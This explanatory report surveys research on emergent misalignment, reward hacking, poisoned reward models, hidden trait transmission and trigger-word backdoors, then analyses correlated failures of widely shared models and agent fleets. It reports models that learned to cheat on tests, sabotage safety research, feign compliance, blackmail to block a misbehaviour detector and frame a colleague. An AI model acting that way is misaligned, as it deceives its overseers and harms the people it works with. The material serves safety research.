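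Some flaws come from post-training rather than pretraining. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until someone adds a misleading cue, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B followed such cues about 5,950 times, and its base model 11 times. Three other model families showed the same pattern. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly without the cue had fewer chances to be misled, but that could hardly explain a 500-fold difference. Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base model followed the cues more often than the post-trained one, possibly because its developers had used post-trained models to select and write some of the pretraining data.

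The distinction matters little to a company that adapts a finished chatbot, because the company inherits the results of both stages. An adapted model doesn't necessarily inherit every defect, but a company that only writes a prompt should expect to inherit most of them.

### A narrow flaw that spreads

A flaw that someone adds to a model can also spread to unrelated tasks. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers did not intend, to about 20 percent of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming.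 It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They ran three comparisons to find out what caused it:

- Models that trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause.
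- Models that trained on the same insecure code, but in reply to users who asked for it (for a class on security, say), did not either.
- Models that trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they did not volunteer harm. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.

The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. An assistant that secretly adds a security flaw to a customer's program is behaving maliciously, and training strengthens that malicious behavior as well as the habit of writing insecure code.

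Other groups have produced the effect without code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport, at rates of up to 40 percent. It also appeared in base models, so it does not depend on post-training, though that comparison is rough. The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so the team had to put its questions inside a programming task, where a malicious answer and an insecure program can be hard to tell apart.

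### Why training finds the broad solution

Training a model on bad medical advice often affects its behaviour outside medicine too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) summarises several studies of why this happens. Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on different kinds of bad advice and found that a similar direction in the models' internal states accounted for the misalignment each time. Adding that direction to an aligned model's states produced misaligned answers, and removing it from a misaligned model's states suppressed them.

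In a 2026 study, Soligo's group compared the broad solution with a narrow one. The size of a change to the weights is its norm:

‖Δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

where each δ is the change in one weight. For the same norm, the broad solution reached a lower loss on the training examples. It was also more robust to small disturbances. A likely reason is that the narrow solution has to do two things, give harmful advice about medicine and recognise when a question is not about medicine. The broad one needs only the first, and the training examples contain no other subjects on which it could be penalised. The narrow solution does exist, and the group could reach it by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

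Ordinary changes to the training schedule don't seem to be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the training step size changed while a model learned from risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at the same or a lower training loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment grew as the loss fell. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early would help. Their model began learning to write insecure code before its misalignment became noticeable, but it kept improving at the task as the misalignment grew, so stopping early would also leave the task only partly learned.

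### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Models can also learn bad behaviour without being given examples of it, through reward hacking during reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learned to cheat on real programming tasks, it also became willing to sabotage safety research and feign compliance.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated this with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. The model could cheat by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. After only 24 training steps, the runs that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

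They then tested the model in quite different situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its company from introducing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also held long conversations with it on a hundred other themes. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat.

Developers who cannot prevent all cheating can still try to break this link with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits the unwanted behaviour. Here, researchers told the model that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was fine in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

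This is the same idea as in the comparison where users asked for insecure code. A model that cheats under ordinary instructions is working against its developer, and training strengthens that disposition along with the trick. If the instructions permit the trick, the model can use it and still follow them, so training puts much less pressure on its behaviour elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could get the same protection in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weak tests. The training seemed to work, as the model praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, with individual runs scoring 0.37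 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

Their explanation is that the documents had to override a connection the model already had. Pretraining text presumably links cheating with dishonesty very often, and 200 million tokens is little by comparison. The documents may even have strengthened the link by mentioning cheating and misalignment together so often. The instruction changes what cheating means in the task at hand, so it does not have to change what the model associates with cheating in general.

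A further experiment supports this. The pair wrote documents that linked reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, an association the model did not have before. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often in its moral reasoning. Documents can therefore steer what a model learns later, at least when they add an association rather than replace one.

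The study used one model and one set of problems, with four or five runs of each kind, and a much larger set of documents might work. Inoculation prompting is not certain to work either. In a similar replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha and colleagues (2026) measured no benefit from it. The method also requires control over training, which the original developer loses once a customer starts to fine-tune the model.

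### Reward models and shared ancestry

A flawed reward model can distort the training of every chatbot that learns from it. In October 2026 Puri and Prakash showed that emergent misalignment affects reward models too. They took a leading reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. They tested it on eight subjects, including law, careers and home repairs. The model never preferred the harmful answer before this training, but afterwards it did so in 88 percent of cases when trained on medicine and 98 percent when trained on finance.

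A control model trained on 1,000 medical pairs to prefer the politer of two sound answers chose harmful advice in 9.5 percent of cases. Any narrow training of this kind pushed the model's representations of good and bad answers closer together, but only training on harmful pairs reversed their order.

The altered models would be easy to miss because their overall score on a standard test of reward models fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still higher than the score of an unaltered reward model from the same series, built on Qwen3. Many developers download reward models from public sites, so an attacker could also offer a poisoned one. Puri and Prakash found that chatbots built on the same base were less vulnerable, but how much less is uncertain because they had to measure chatbots and reward models in different ways.

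A flaw can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Training a copy on the fine-tuned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect.

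This works only if the two models share a base or have very closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of the result. Suppose both models start from the same weights, the first takes a small training step Δ₁, and the second takes a small step Δ₂ towards imitating the first on any data at all. Then

Δ₁ · Δ₂ ≥ 0

so the second model never moves against the first one's change, and almost always moves partly along with it. The numbers contain no message about crime or violence that a filter could find. They carry traces of the first model's weights, which only a near relative can pick up. Companies that build on the same foundation model and train on one another's outputs are exposed to this in a way that users of unrelated models are not.

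### How uneven the effect is

Emergent misalignment varies a lot from model to model. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in the most recent one they tested. Size doesn't fully explain the variation, because other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion weights. Puri and Prakash trained two ordinary language models with 8 billion weights on harmful advice, and between 1 and 8 percent of the models' answers were misaligned.

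It varies just as much between questions. The next table shows how often the altered Llama reward models preferred a harmful answer when given some of the general questions from Betley and colleagues. The original model never did on these questions.

| Subject of the question | After medical training | After financial training |
|---|---|---|
| Being fed up with a husband | 69% | 90% |
| Making money quickly | 21% | 68% |
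| Being bored | 8% | 45% |
| Ruling the world | 1% | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0% | 3% |

The training pairs consisted of advice, and the worst results came on requests for advice. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models misbehaved more when they had to format their answers as Python code. Some of the variation between questions predates the narrow training. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation from the model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning. A short list of test questions can therefore make a model look much safer or much worse than it is.

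### Whether later training removes it

Researchers have studied how to prevent these flaws more than how to fix them. In 2025, an OpenAI team led by Miles Wang reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment. This suggests that the narrow training had shifted the balance between dispositions the model already had, and that a little more training could shift it back.

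In a study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model standard safety training with chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Jose and Stastny describe a similar pattern in an OpenAI study, where documents about good behaviour improved a model's scores in situations close to those in the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic ones.

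Repairs are also hard to verify. Betley and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the request, so a test without that word would not reveal the problem. A company that retrains a faulty model should at least test it on the work it will do, with the same tools and prompt formats, because good behavior in a chat window may be weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

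## How widely a few models are used

The harm a flaw in a model can do depends partly on the model's reach, meaning how many people, organisations and products depend on it, directly or indirectly. One could measure reach by counting the people who use the developer's own app, the businesses that pay the developer, or the products that other companies build on the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, one could also count the models derived from it. The most informative measure would be the number of decisions that all these people, businesses, products and models affect. Developers often publish numbers of users and customers, but the other figures are rare or missing.

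### Users and customers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reported that the leading AI systems together had at least 700 million weekly users. OpenAI put the figure for ChatGPT alone at about 1.2 billion in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, though OpenAI has not disclosed how the subscriptions divide between individuals and companies.

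Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Adding this total to another product's would double-count the many people who use both. A monthly count also includes people who open the app only once or twice.

Estimates of business use vary more. Benaich (2026) compares several in *AI adoption in 2026*. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' card payments and bills, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September. McKinsey's figure is higher partly because many respondents worked for very large companies, where use by one department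 is enough to count. Ramp's figure leaves out firms that use only free versions, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

The ranking of the leading developers depends heavily on the measure. In the next table, the number of people who use Anthropic's Claude app is an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. The payment figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The last column uses a survey by the technology site VentureBeat, in which 162 firms named their main platform for building AI agents. Marshall (2026) describes the survey in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

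| Developer | People who use its chatbot app | US businesses that paid it, August 2026 | Firms that named its agent platform as their main one, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week (December 2026) | 39.8% | 33% |
| Google | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | – | 24% |
| Anthropic | 56 million a month (second quarter of 2026) | 43.8% | 11% |

ChatGPT has roughly 20 times as many users as the Claude app, yet more of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic than OpenAI. Judging Anthropic's reach by its app would badly underestimate it. The agent survey is small, and only 18 firms in it chose Anthropic, so its percentages are rough.

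### Use that no user count shows

User counts leave out people who encounter a model inside another product. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) describes Google Search as a single experience that includes AI Overviews and AI Mode. A person can read an AI-written answer there without opening the Gemini app. OpenAI's Sarah Friar (2026) reports 2.5 million business customers in *The Work Now Within Reach* and says outside developers extend the company's reach "by building applications for needs we would not have identified ourselves".

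Traffic through a developer's API, the connection that lets other software use a model, gives some idea of this indirect use. Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40 percent more than three months earlier, according to Rijo. But nobody can work out the number of users from the number of tokens, because a programming agent that works all night may use as many tokens as thousands of short conversations.

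A hospital that buys software for writing discharge summaries can easily lose sight of the model underneath. This example is invented, but its parts are ordinary:

1. A developer trains a model and lets a cloud company sell access to it. The developer may learn how many tokens the cloud company sold, but not which products used them.
2. The cloud company sells access to a software firm. It knows the firm's name and the size of its bill, but probably not that doctors rely on the output.
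3. The software firm builds the summary writer and sells it to 200 hospitals. It knows which model it uses, but not what the model learned from, since developers often keep their training data secret.
4. A hospital knows the product and the firm that sold it. Its contract may name the cloud company, which handles patient data, without naming the model. The software firm may also change the model without telling the hospital.
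5. A patient's family doctor reads the summary and may not know that a model wrote it.

If 200 hospitals use a model to describe the condition of the patients they discharge, and each discharges 50 patients a day, the model describes 10,000 people a day. The developer might count this as one business customer and no users, or not count it at all if a cloud company keeps the account.

A bank can depend on a single model without noticing. If it buys a fraud checker from one firm and an assistant for loan officers from another, both products may run on the same model. Bengio and colleagues write that use across so many sectors makes it hard for both developers and regulators to know everything that a model supports.

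Open-weight models are even harder to track, because anyone who downloads one can alter it, rename it and pass it on. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen series. That figure is old, covers only publicly shared models, and does not measure how many are used. The reward model that Puri and Prakash altered was derived from Llama. Any chatbot trained with it would also depend on Llama, but no one could detect that from download counts.

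No one seems to have published a figure for how many decisions these models affect, although it would be the best guide to possible harm. No single company has the information needed to produce one. The firms between a model's developer and a hospital have little reason to combine what the developer knows about the model with what the hospital knows about its patients. For the same reason, outsiders usually cannot find out which models run in hospital and banking software.

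### Older systems with a wide reach

Predictive models were widely used before foundation models. FICO says that 90 percent of the top American lenders use its credit scores, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial score that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. They cited industry estimates that tools of this kind rated about 200 million people a year.

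That score also had a serious flaw: it used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A single-purpose system can therefore spread one mistake across a whole country.

A foundation model can also spread a mistake across many kinds of work. A flaw in a credit score affects lending, and insurance and renting where companies use the score for them, but people can list these uses. A flaw in a language model could affect loan letters, discharge summaries and program code in the same week. Users of a credit score usually know they depend on it because they buy the score itself, whereas the hospital in the example bought a summary writer and might learn which model it depended on only after something went wrong.

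### Single points of failure

Bengio and colleagues argue that a widely shared model is a single point of failure. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, support products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one could do damage in several sectors at once. Buying from a different developer may not solve the problem, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Developers cannot test every use in advance, and repairing a model after its release disrupts the work of those who rely on it.

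This shows that a very broad failure is possible, but not how likely one is. Products differ in their filters, prompts and further training, and Steed and colleagues found that fine-tuning data can matter far more than a flaw in the base model. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that there was little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure.

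The same edition explains why there are so few leading models. A developer has to pay for chips, data and skilled staff long before it earns anything, and the leading companies have advantages that reinforce themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that high profits help the leaders build more powerful models sooner. These models can do more jobs in more products, which the paper suggests also gives them more ways to malfunction.

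Steinhardt argues in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a reply to the Stanford report, that shared foundations may also make flaws slower to correct. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and images that are hard to change, and known problems such as harmful stereotypes were still unfixed when Steinhardt wrote. Steinhardt estimates that a new ability takes six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. By the time a problem becomes obvious, society may depend on the models too much to start again.

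Some flaws are easier to fix when many customers share one model. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can repair a fault once for every customer, whereas 200 hospitals with 200 separate systems would need 200 repairs. Steinhardt's argument is stronger for flaws that come from text that all the developers train on, since customers cannot escape those by changing supplier. It is also strong for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after publishing it and nobody can make the owners of the copies install a corrected version.

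### Switching and combining models

Dependence is less dangerous if customers can leave. Technically, they often can, because a programmer may only need to change the model's name and the address to which the software sends its requests. Businesses have moved much of their spending in a short time. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the share of firms that are paying customers, but that it could lose customers if firms looked for cheaper models. Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026.

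In Ramp's data, the average price of a million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by about September, as one would expect where suppliers compete. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced price cuts, and some firms had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The most powerful models' share of all tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent to 45 percent.

But the cheaper models that gained most were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, which come from the same two developers. Only 6.4 percent of the businesses that paid for AI used open models, or 3.6 percent of all businesses in the data. Ramp thinks even this is too high, because it counts customers of routing services, which send requests to both open and closed models. But the method would miss firms that run downloaded models on their own computers, so the true figure could be higher. Chinese models have attracted firms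 that want to save money on particular tasks, but Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic. So far, competition has lowered prices more than it has increased the number of developers that businesses depend on.

Many firms do use more than one supplier. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, reported that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The share must have risen a lot since then. In August 2026, 43.8 percent paid Anthropic and 39.8 percent paid OpenAI, while only about 55.9 percent (the September figure) paid for any AI at all. The overlap is therefore at least

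43.8 + 39.8 − 55.9 = 27.7 percent

of all the businesses, or about half of those that pay for AI.

A company that pays two suppliers does not necessarily have a backup. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. Each team would then still depend on one model, and a fault in either would stop part of the company's work. Other firms may be trying a second supplier before settling on one. Individuals also seem to add products more than they replace them. Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT only 5 percent less a month later, according to the Sensor Tower figures that ICTbusiness cites.

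Switching probably gets harder as firms hand longer tasks to agents. An agent platform holds the instructions, permissions and connections to other software that a firm has set up, and moving these takes more work than sending a question to a different chatbot. Marshall reports that 52 of the 75 firms in the VentureBeat survey that used OpenAI's platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The difference may reflect lock-in, or OpenAI's platform may suit more firms.

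Switching models also requires new tests, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. In Gupta's experiment, adding examples to the prompt made a small Llama model much worse at sorting requests. The software firm in the hospital example could replace its model in an afternoon, but someone would then have to read a few hundred summaries to check that the new model does not leave out drug allergies.

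## Why sharing one model changes the size of failures

If the software firm in the hospital example doubles its sales and its summary writer stays as accurate, about twice as many patients will get a faulty summary. The total would be the same if an unrelated firm had won the new customers with an equally accurate product. Expected harm grows in proportion to use, whether or not the users share a model.

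Sharing a model makes failures happen at the same time. If 1,000 hospitals run 1,000 unrelated systems, and each system fails on one day in a hundred, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day. If they all run one model that fails just as often, most days pass without a failure, but on about four days a year all 1,000 hospitals have one. The average yearly total is the same in both cases.

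### How much the number of failures varies

Let N be the number of deployments, meaning separate places where an organisation uses a model. Let p be the probability that any one of them fails on a given day, and X the number that fail that day. The expected value of X is Np, however the failures are related. The variance of X, which measures how far it tends to stray from that average, is

Var(X) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

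where r is the correlation between the failures of any two deployments. At r = 0 the failure of one deployment gives no information about another, and at r = 1 they all fail together or not at all. The formula assumes that every deployment has the same p and every pair the same r. It comes from adding up the parts: each deployment contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes r times that amount.

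The table uses N = 1,000 and p = 0.01. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in failures, like the average.

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance that a deployment fails if a given other one has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 100% |

If 1,000 hospitals use the same model, a correlation of 0.01 between failures at any two of them more than triples the standard deviation of the total number of failures, compared with independent failures. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two hospitals, but its effect adds up across the nearly half a million pairs that 1,000 deployments form.

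Correlation between failures limits how much adding deployments can reduce variation in the share that fails each day. At r = 0, that share approaches 1 percent as N grows. At r = 0.1, its standard deviation never falls below √(p(1 − p)r), or about 3 percentage points.

Groups of deployments with the same variance can also have very different worst days. In one group of 1,000 deployments, about 110 might fail on nine days in a hundred and almost none on the other days. In a second group of the same size, all 1,000 might fail on one day in a thousand and about nine on an ordinary day. Both groups have p of about 0.01 and r of about 0.1. A hospital network with enough spare staff to cover 110 failures would cope with every bad day in the first group but be overwhelmed on the day all 1,000 failed in the second.

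### When one better model is safer

The developer of a widely used model can afford more testing and better engineers than 1,000 small developers could. If its model halves p to 0.005, but all 1,000 deployments now fail together, expected failures fall from 10 a day to 5.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the shared model is better. Sorting customer complaints is probably close to this case, since a customer whose complaint goes to the wrong desk is hardly worse off when other companies misdirect complaints too.

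In other cases, each failure makes the others worse. Ten hospitals that lose their summary writer can borrow staff from their neighbours, but if all 1,000 lose it, there is nobody to borrow from. A simple way to represent this is to let harm equal X², so that twice as many simultaneous failures do four times the harm. Expected harm is then

E[X²] = Var(X) + (Np)²

With separate models, the expected harm is 9.9 + 100, or about 110. With the better shared model, it is 0.005 × 1,000², or 5,000. The shared model fails half as often, but its expected harm is about 45 times as high.

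To break even under this rule, the shared model would have to fail on about one day in 9,100, making it 91 times as reliable as the separate models. It could also break even at p = 0.005 if r were about 0.016, for instance because the hospitals' own filters and checks caught most of the common faults. Real deployments lie between the extremes, and even different models make some of the same mistakes.

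The square is only an illustration. If harm is X raised to any power above about 1.15, the shared model in this example is worse. Some costs, however, grow more slowly than the number of failures, such as the cost of a single repair that serves all of the developer's customers. Where these costs dominate, sharing saves a great deal.

A hospital that chooses for itself has little reason to consider any of this. The shared model cuts its own risk of failure from 1 percent a day to 0.5 percent, so it picks that model, and so does every other hospital. The shared model's record will also look reassuring for a long time. It has a 61 percent chance of causing no failures in 100 days, whereas separate models would cause at least one failure almost every day.

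### Systematic and systemic risk

Finance distinguishes systemic risk, which threatens a whole system, from systematic risk, which many participants share. Because systematic risk is shared, it does not average out when an investor holds more assets or a company runs more systems. A spelling checker that gets one word wrong for a billion people carries systematic risk but is unlikely to make a whole system fail.

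Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that a shared foundation model can turn systematic risk into systemic risk. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but do not write on its behalf. They study AI agents, which take actions such as moving money or changing records, and call a group of agents a fleet. Their mathematics applies equally to agents that write code or sort patients by urgency.

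They start from a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability that a borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank then loses, times the amount owed. For an agent this becomes

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes without review. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, which is about 5 percent when h = 0.004 and T = 12. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the fraction that nobody detects and repairs in time. Blast radius is how much the agent can reach, such as the number of accounts it is allowed to change.

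Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the average loss if the factors get worse together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial step from 0.4 to 18 percent, cuts the recoverable part of the loss from 85 to 25 percent and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. The product of the averages is $838 per session, but the true average loss is $1,775. Only 3 percent of the simulated sessions involve an attack, yet attacks account for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions.

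In the same simulation, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in all but the worst 1 percent of cases. In a fleet of 256 agents that fail independently, bad luck for one usually coincides with good luck for others, so the reserve falls to $153 per agent. When the 256 agents share a model, the reserve falls only to $782 per agent, about five times what independent agents need.

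Nagaraj and Lee chose all these figures as plausible illustrations and did not estimate them from real deployments, so the fivefold difference is not a measurement of the effect.

### A loss that does not shrink

They also prove that the effect persists however large the fleet becomes. In a slightly simplified notation, the harm from agent k is

Lₖ = J + ξₖ

J is a shock that hits every agent at once, such as a bad model update. It has size M with probability s and is otherwise zero. The term ξₖ is the agent's own independent harm, with average μ. To measure bad outcomes, they take expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst fraction t of cases. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm approaches

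μ + Ms/t

provided that s is no larger than t. Their example uses M = 1, s = 0.03, t = 0.05 and μ = 0.15. The shock occurs in 3 percent of cases, and these make up three-fifths of the worst 5 percent, so it adds 0.6 to the usual 0.15. The result is 0.75, compared with average harm of 0.18 over all cases. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

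Bank regulators have used the same idea to model loan portfolios since the early 2000s, with the state of the economy as the common factor. A bank with a million small loans can largely ignore the bad luck of individual borrowers, but a recession hurts many of them at once.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that policy should limit dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. Their formula supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the comparison removes the shock but changes nothing else. Separate models might well be worse at ordinary work. If their average harm were 0.3 instead of 0.15, a large fleet of them would do more harm on average than the shared model (0.3 against 0.18) but much less in the worst 5 percent of cases (0.3 against 0.75). Whether to share then depends on how much ordinary harm people will accept to avoid a rare disaster, which can't be settled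 mathematically.

### Faults that spread between agents

A common shock reaches every agent directly. A fault can also start in one agent and pass to others through shared tools, passwords or files. Suppose that each agent has c such links on average and that a fault crosses a link with probability q. Early in an outbreak, each affected agent then passes the fault to about

β = cq

others. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. With ten links per agent and an 8 percent chance of crossing each one, β is 0.8 and a fault reaches about five agents on average, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. If β is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a fixed share S of the fleet, where

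S = 1 − exp(−βS)

If the chance of crossing rises from 8 to 12 percent, β becomes 1.2 and S becomes 31 percent. At β = 2, S is 80 percent. A small change in how agents connect can therefore cause a large change in S near the threshold, and a fleet that has had only small outbreaks may be close to that threshold.

Using different models can lower q, since an attack written for one model often fails on another. Dividing the fleet into isolated parts limits the damage without changing β. At β = 2, splitting the fleet into four equal parts cuts the largest outbreak from 80 to 20 percent of the fleet if it starts in only one part. An attacker who can start in all four at once can still infect 80 percent of the fleet.

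Harm can also spread through messages between agents. A compromised agent can ask another to do something harmful and make the request look authorised. In Nagaraj and Lee's main version, the effects of technical links and messages add up, so links with a β of 0.8 and messages that add 0.4 together put the fleet over the threshold. They suspect that using different models would be a weaker defence against such messages, because a persuasive request targets a task and need not exploit a particular model's code, but they leave this as a question for experiments.

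They also show that agents with nothing in common can still produce correlated losses if they follow one another more closely in a crisis. This part rests on the untested conjecture that language models become more deferential under stress. An experiment they cite, by Hansen and Lee (2025), suggests that the models start out fairly independent, because they followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for financial professionals.

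The threshold is a standard result for random networks, which assumes that links form at random. Real agents would probably cluster around a few popular tools, which would move the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that it would also be hard to estimate from past incidents, because a common shock and a fault that spreads from agent to agent can look the same in aggregate data.

### Why they favour prevention

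A bank can reverse a wrong entry in its own books but may never recover a payment to a criminal abroad. For harm of this kind, Nagaraj and Lee find that the large-fleet expected shortfall is

θ[φ₀ + g(φ − φ₀)(1 − v)s/t]

θ is the size of the harm. An exposed agent takes the irreversible action with probability φ during the shock and φ₀ at other times, g is the share of the fleet that is exposed, and v is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. Prevention here means making the action impossible or less likely in advance, for example by giving agents no permission to make large transfers.

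With θ = 1, φ = 0.5, φ₀ = 0.01 and the whole fleet exposed, the result is 0.304. Prevention of strength 0.5 lowers it to 0.157, and complete prevention lowers it to 0.01. Exposing only half the fleet to the shock has the same effect as prevention of strength 0.5. The formula does not include the quality of detection or the number of agents.

Detection is missing because the model assumes that it works only after the action, when it is too late, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Nagaraj and Lee note that in the single-agent version, review can partly replace prevention if a reviewer can stop some irreversible actions in time. Many real systems allow this. For example, a bank that holds large transfers for an hour gives its fraud team time to detect and stop fraudulent ones. The practical advice that still holds is to find the actions that nobody could stop or undo,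 and to decide before deployment whether an agent should be able to take them.

A later chapter of the monograph discusses the hospitals' incentive problem. Each operator pays for its own prevention while others share the benefit, so operators who decide separately spend too little on prevention. The shortfall is larger when an operator's failure can affect more of the system.

### Automated trading before foundation models

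Long before foundation models existed, investors learned that similar automated strategies can lose money together. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a computer-guided rule for limiting losses by selling stock index futures as prices fell. One fund could follow this rule without much effect on the market. When funds with tens of billions of dollars followed it at once, their sales pushed prices down, and the rule then required them to sell more. An official American inquiry found that these sales played a large part in the crash. Shares also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so it can't have been the only cause.

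In August 2007 many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, while the stock market as a whole moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type, which lost nearly 7 percent in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. From indirect evidence, they infer that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, which drove down the prices of shares that similar funds also held and led some of those funds to sell too. The funds had written their programs separately, but they had drawn on much the same research and price data.

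In both episodes the programs could work as designed and still cause joint losses. Testing one fund's program alone would not have revealed the problem, because selling made sense for a single fund. The correlation r in the variance formula should therefore cover any harmful behaviour that systems share, including behaviour that looks correct in each system.

These cases also count against the claim in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional, because the pension funds did not plan to sell together. The paper more plausibly warns that agents trained on overlapping data and similar foundation models may arrive at similar strategies without any agreement between their owners.

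Language models could make such similarity harder to see. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and then review one another's work. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one language model, their apparent variety can become "a single hidden bet". The methods are ordinary calculations and remain different, so the risk is mainly in the reviews, where a shared blind spot could lead every agent to approve the same bad portfolio. The paper suggests running the agents on several foundation models.

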